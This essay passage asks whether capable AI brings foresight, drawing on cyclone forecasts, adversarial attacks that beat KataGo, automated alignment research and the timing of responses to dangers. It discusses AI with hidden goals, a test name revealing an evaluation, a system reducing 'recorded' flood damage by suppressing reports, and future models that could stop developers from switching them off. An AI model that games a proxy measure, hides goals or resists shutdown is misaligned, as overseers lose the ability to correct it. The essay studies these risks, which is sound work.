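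AI forecasts of strong cyclones are already very good when the training data include such storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that one model located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 better than a leading physics-based system, although it underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes another system that also learned from a special database of cyclones and forecast storm strength better than specialised models. More examples seem to help a great deal, but there are none of a kind of event that has never happened.

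The cyclone experiment tests one part of the estimating step of foresight, judging how severe a problem will be. It doesn't test noticing, because the storm has already been identified when the forecast begins.

### A superhuman player and an unfamiliar trick

A lack of data can't explain every failure on something new. In the board game Go, the rules never change and both players can see every stone. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that programs trained specifically to beat it won more than 97% of their games against it.

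Programs that didn't play Go well beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. The same trick worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

This weakens the argument from chess that a stronger player can be expected to cope with whatever the opponent tries. That is true of ordinary opponents, against whom KataGo was strong. But KataGo wasn't "efficient" in Arbital's sense, because anyone who knows the trick can predict its blunder. A system can therefore be superhuman by the usual measure without meeting the definition that guarantees good foresight.

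Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none stopped attackers that could adapt to the defence.

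*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, reports one encouraging result, that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. KataGo could learn to counter an attack it had already met, but this didn't prepare it for different ones. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for defence because the programs are extremely strong and the game is narrow and built around dealing with an opponent. Defence could be harder in a messier setting.

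The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo because its attackers trained specifically against it, while floods and viruses aren't designed to exploit a forecaster's weaknesses. The result applies best to dangers from people or other AI systems, which can look for weak points. The tests also ended in 2024, so they can't show how a current general-purpose model would do.

KataGo failed mostly because it didn't detect the danger in time to respond, even though it had the full board position at every move. The danger was predictable in principle, unlike the date of a storm months ahead, and a player more capable of reasoning about these positions would have seen it. Winning more games against ordinary opponents was a poor measure of that capability.

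### Rehearsing for the first encounter

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can adapt to something new after encountering it. The cyclone experiment tests whether a system can extrapolate beyond its data, and the attacks on KataGo test whether it can anticipate an opponent. The three tests used different kinds of AI in different years, so their results can't be ranked on one scale. But a high score for adapting doesn't show that a system can also extrapolate or anticipate.

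How much foresight matters depends on how often the first encounter with a danger is fatal. Suppose a system can't foresee dangers but learns perfectly from one encounter with each, and it faces ten new ones. If each first encounter has a 1% chance of being fatal, the system survives all ten about 90% of the time, compared with about 11% if the chance is 20%.

A capable system could improve these odds by rehearsing the danger in a simulation, where it could make mistakes and adapt before the real event. Astra's game models, with their checks of predictions against outcomes, are a small example of this. If first encounters were usually safe to simulate, the skill that ARC-AGI-3 measures could substitute for much of the foresight a system would otherwise need.

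Simulating an unprecedented danger is difficult because the simulation has to be accurate where there are no data to check it. A rehearsal that used the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms would have led people to expect Hurricane Lee to fade. Physics-based models have an advantage because their equations still apply to conditions outside the historical record. Even so, having the rules isn't always enough. KataGo had all the rules of Go, and its repeated training against new attackers was a form of rehearsal, but there were always strategies that this training hadn't covered.

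Somebody also has to decide what to rehearse. American officials could run the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019 because they had already thought of a flu pandemic. An AI that adapts very well could have run many more such exercises, but it would still have needed a list of dangers to choose from.

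## Whether large problems can be left to a superintelligence

Some people think a sufficiently capable AI would solve large problems so quickly that humans would not need to do much about them beforehand. If they are right, it matters less whether capability brings foresight, because the AI could deal with each problem once somebody noticed it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2024 essay that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" will eventually become commonplace, as Capital Brief reported. He was just as confident that AI's own faults would be fixed, writing "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems," as quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 of a future without ageing, illness, pollution, hunger or poverty.

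None of these predictions includes a recommendation to neglect the problems in the meantime. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came closer to recommending that in October 2024, when interviewers asked him about AI's energy use. According to Business Insider, he said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong.

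Some researchers have a more detailed plan for alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on proposals by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. Developers first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and check that these agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. People and agents then study the next generation of AI together and judge whether it is safe. If they judge it safe, it helps them study the generation after that, and people hand over more of the work each time. Supporters of the plan hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the existing agents can always manage the next step.

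Waiting for better tools is often sensible. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, for example, there is little point in spending heavily on a slow manual search today. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give this example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but they argue that work on many other problems cannot be put off.

### Why some challenges cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why an aligned superintelligence could come too late to solve other problems for us. They are replying to a simple argument for working only on alignment, which holds that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over whatever else we prepare, and that an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. They accept much of this argument.

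Some challenges arrive before superintelligence does. A politician or the head of an AI company might use moderately advanced AI to seize power over a country. A later superintelligence might have foreseen this and known how to prevent it, but by then the people who seized power would control the superintelligence. AI that spreads persuasive falsehoods could also arrive before AI that helps people govern it. People can delay some challenges. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems until people have had time to think about how to share them.

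The best opportunity to deal with other challenges comes long before they arrive. The rules governments are now setting on autonomous weapons could affect how many countries later build armies of drones. In their March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A superintelligence that arrived while such an agreement was in force might see that a rule was bad, but it would have to persuade the countries that benefited from the rule to give it up.

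Some measures also take years however good the idea behind them is. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn unfamiliar subjects, and voters usually have to wait for the next election to replace a leader. If a superintelligence arrives at time S, a measure takes a time L, and the measure has to be in place by time T, then waiting works only if

S + L ≤ T.

Suppose a superintelligence arrives in 2035, a treaty takes six years to negotiate, and the danger becomes irreversible in 2038. Negotiations would have to begin by 2032, so even a perfect prediction of the danger in 2035 would come three years too late. The superintelligence might speed up the negotiations, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would always speed them up dramatically, because people would still have to understand the treaty and agree to it.

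They illustrate how slow people are by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. A superintelligent adviser would help, but only if the president had time to listen and trusted the advice.

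The last reason is that agreement is easier while nobody knows who will gain. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. Suppose also that each country values a share s of the world's resources at √s, which means that going from nothing to a fifth matters more to it than going from four fifths to everything. Without an agreement, the race is worth 0.5 to each country on average. If the winner has to give the loser 20%, it is worth

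0.5 · √0.8 + 0.5 · √0.2 ≈ 0.67,

so both countries should sign. Once the race is over, sharing would reduce the winner's value from 1 to 0.89, and it would have no selfish reason to agree. Better foresight doesn't help here, and it could do harm. An AI that reliably predicted the winner in advance would end the uncertainty that made the agreement attractive.

This reason is less secure than the others because the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, though they hope AI could help. Early rules can also lock in mistakes. If a space treaty lasts 60 years, its mistakes may last as long, and the people who write it will know less than their successors. This favours early measures that keep options open, such as the agreement to delay settling other stars, over detailed rules about who gets what.

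It is also hard to prepare for challenges that nobody can foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges even if they had tried. They therefore recommend general preparations, such as training public servants to use AI and removing rules that keep the most advanced models out of sensitive government work. Otherwise, an AI might predict a danger without the warning reaching the officials responsible for dealing with it.

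### Making climate change worse in the hope of a fix

Schmidt's bet goes further than waiting, because he accepts that a known problem will get worse in the meantime. Elsayed-Ali (2025) reports that Google's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres' energy use.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that betting on a superintelligence to solve climate change is unacceptable, whichever kind of superintelligence we imagine. One kind would have every mental ability to the highest possible degree. Nobody knows how to build it, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer would come too late. A more limited system would be easier to build and quicker to use, but it might lack abilities that the problem requires. Nobody can say in advance which abilities those are, so developers could leave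 one out without knowing it.

The paper's second argument is that climate change is hard to solve partly because very many people and countries would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and be ready in time, and there may be no such solution. This is a good point against the view that the only obstacle is a lack of cleverness. People noticed climate change long ago and have a fair idea of how to limit it, so what is missing is mostly the fourth step of foresight, acting in time.

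The first argument is weaker. It assumes that a more intelligent system has to examine more possibilities, when much of intelligence is knowing which ones to ignore. The paper's case for doubting that AI will become capable enough also relies heavily on criticisms from 2019 to 2024, and AI systems have since roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions. A superintelligence wouldn't have to persuade every country to make sacrifices if it found a source of clean energy cheaper than coal. The paper allows for such a cheap and easy solution, but says there is a significant chance that no AI will find one.

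Schmidt could also say that the paper makes the wrong comparison. It warns that the attempt could cost humanity its existence, but AI development is responsible for only part of the world's emissions, and much of the danger would remain without it. We should compare the extra damage with the extra chance of a fix. The bet helps the climate if

Δp · V > d,

where d is the damage from the additional emissions, V is the damage that a fix would prevent, and Δp is how much the additional AI development raises the chance of a fix in time. If V is 100 and d is 1, faster development has to raise that chance by more than one percentage point.

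That is harder than it sounds, because Δp is only the increase in the chance of a solution that comes from developing AI faster. If slower development would produce the same fix five years later, and five years makes little difference, Δp is close to zero and the extra emissions bring almost no benefit to the climate. Schmidt gave no estimate of Δp in the remarks that Business Insider reported. Most of the people who suffer the extra damage would also not be the ones who decided to take the bet. A company can reasonably hope that AI will help with the climate, but without a defensible estimate of Δp, that hope doesn't justify higher emissions now.

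### What thinking cannot replace

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that even an extremely intelligent AI would be slow to solve many problems. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he rejects "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the published research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, which take time because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Similarly, physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

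Kelly thinks simulations help less than people hope. A simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and nobody can be sure the missing part is unimportant until they check the results against the real thing. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

Kelly is right that simulations leave things out, but this often does no harm. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore almost everything about the Moon except its mass and motion. They can do this because people have checked the models against a long record of eclipses. Kelly's argument is most convincing for a new disease or a new kind of machine, because nobody has such a record for those.

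MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, much less. They still think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. A better scientist can also get more from the same amount of time, but still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project plans to run ten year-long experiments one after another, which would take ten years. An AI that could design all ten in advance and run them side by side would finish in one year. If it could see that only three were needed, but that each depended on the one before, it would finish in three.

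Kelly agrees that AI will greatly speed up discovery and objects only to the idea that it will do so instantly. His argument is therefore a reason to start early rather than to expect little from AI. If some part of every solution takes a year, an AI that notices a problem a year ahead gains time that faster thinking can't make up.

### Ten problems that people had already named

Alignment research has provided a direct test of how well AI solves problems that people give it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults of language models. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Two of the paper's three authors are at Anthropic or its fellowship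 programme.

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. They shared their results with one another. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to train on the test questions.

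The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raises a score from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so it was zero if any fraction was zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero overall.

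The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top-ranked method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The faults became less common but didn't disappear. In comparison runs on sycophancy, for instance, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A more revealing result is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction,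 so they apparently didn't need people to tell them how to solve the problem.

The agents did need people to tell them what the problem was. The researchers supplied the benchmarks and chose the ten faults because other scientists had already studied them widely. When they gave the agents only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Even a known problem needs several good benchmarks. A new problem has none, and Chen and colleagues say that without benchmarks the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against".

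An AI could perhaps find the new problems too, but systems that write their own forecasting questions have so far relied on topics that people had already written about. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI from what developers know about the present one, with past generations providing the answers. This would be one of the few real tests of whether a model can notice new problems, because it would have to name the fault itself. However, there have been only a few generations of capable models to learn from, and the record contains only the faults that somebody eventually noticed.

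The study does support one form of the plan to solve alignment problems as they arise. If a new fault first appears in a mild form, and people notice it and write good tests for it, AI agents may be able to reduce it within days. But some faults may show up only when an AI works on its own for days, and each attempt to observe and correct them would take far longer than half an hour.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a more serious difficulty. In most sciences, later experiments expose researchers' mistakes. Nobody can safely test a very powerful AI by releasing it and seeing whether it does something terrible, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. If AI agents produce that evidence, it may contain mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py",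 and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Ten studies that share a false assumption could all be wrong. Developers might then release a dangerous system believing they had solved the problem, and have no chance to correct the error.

### Predicting a more intelligent successor

Another argument against solving alignment problems as they arise is that the problems may become harder to predict as AI becomes more intelligent. A weaker agent can't predict every action of a stronger one, just as nobody can predict Stockfish's moves without being as good at chess. The better an AI understands the world, the more an observer has to understand to predict what it will do.

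Knowing an AI's goals might be enough for safety, even if nobody can predict its every action. But a small error about those goals matters more as the AI gets better at pursuing them. Suppose developers want an AI to reduce flood damage, but it has learned to reduce recorded flood damage. A weak system would probably do much the same for either goal, such as repairing pumps and improving warnings, so its behavior would not reveal the error. A much more capable system might discover that it is easier to stop people from reporting damage.

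The argument shows that an agent can't perfectly predict a stronger one, but not how quickly useful predictions get worse as the gap in ability grows, or that researchers can't compensate with better ways to examine a model's internal workings. The plan to automate alignment research is also meant to keep the gap small by having each generation of models study only the next. Whether this works depends on whether the problem gets harder faster than AI gets better at helping with it, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell.

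The automated researchers provide only a little evidence. In the main experiments, a leading model worked on models far less capable than itself, which is the opposite of what the plan requires. In a more relevant test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch index, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A slightly weaker model can therefore do useful work on a slightly stronger one. But the audit covered the same ten faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 would have noticed a different one.

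### When a quick reaction is enough

How far quick problem-solving can replace foresight depends on how fast a problem develops and whether the damage is reversible. For example, a new pesticide might kill bees slowly enough that they would recover if farmers switched to a harmless substitute within ten years. A dangerous virus that escaped from a laboratory, however, might spread too widely to eradicate after three weeks.

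| | Pesticide | Virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to notice the problem | 1 year | 10 days |
| Time for people to devise a remedy | 1 year | 90 days |
| Time for a superintelligence to devise one | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time to test and apply the remedy | 1 year | 60 days |
| Time until the harm is permanent | 10 years | 21 days |

Nobody needs to foresee the problem with the pesticide, because people could react to it within three years and a superintelligence within about two. After the first year, a superintelligence would even have time to try eight substitutes one after another before the ten years were up. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all eight would fail only about 0.4% of the time.

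In the virus example, people would take 160 days to respond and a superintelligence would take 71, both too late. A still more intelligent system would gain at most one day by thinking faster. Even if it noticed the virus immediately, it would need 60 days to test and administer a vaccine, for the reason Kelly gives. To respond in time, it would have to cut those 60 days to 10. That might be possible if it found a much quicker way to test vaccines, but nobody should count on it.

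Foresight would solve the problem if work on the vaccine began at least 40 days before the virus escaped. Nobody would have to predict the date of the escape, which may be impossible. If laboratories had already tested a vaccine against the whole family of viruses and could distribute it in 8 days, the response would take 18 days, including the 10 needed to notice the outbreak. Alternatively, if quarantine rules slowed the spread so that the virus took 80 days to get out of control instead of 21, a superintelligence that needed 71 days would succeed. With either measure in place, a quick reaction would be enough, but somebody would have to think of this kind of virus and prepare before it escaped.

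Many real problems don't fit either column. Climate change is slow enough to leave time to react, but much of its damage is hard to undo, so there is little room for failed attempts. A misaligned AI might resemble the pesticide at first, because developers can retrain a weak model or switch it off. A later model that could stop them would be more like the virus. Developers who plan to fix alignment problems as they appear would have to anticipate this change before they built the later model, while the problems they could see still looked easy to correct.
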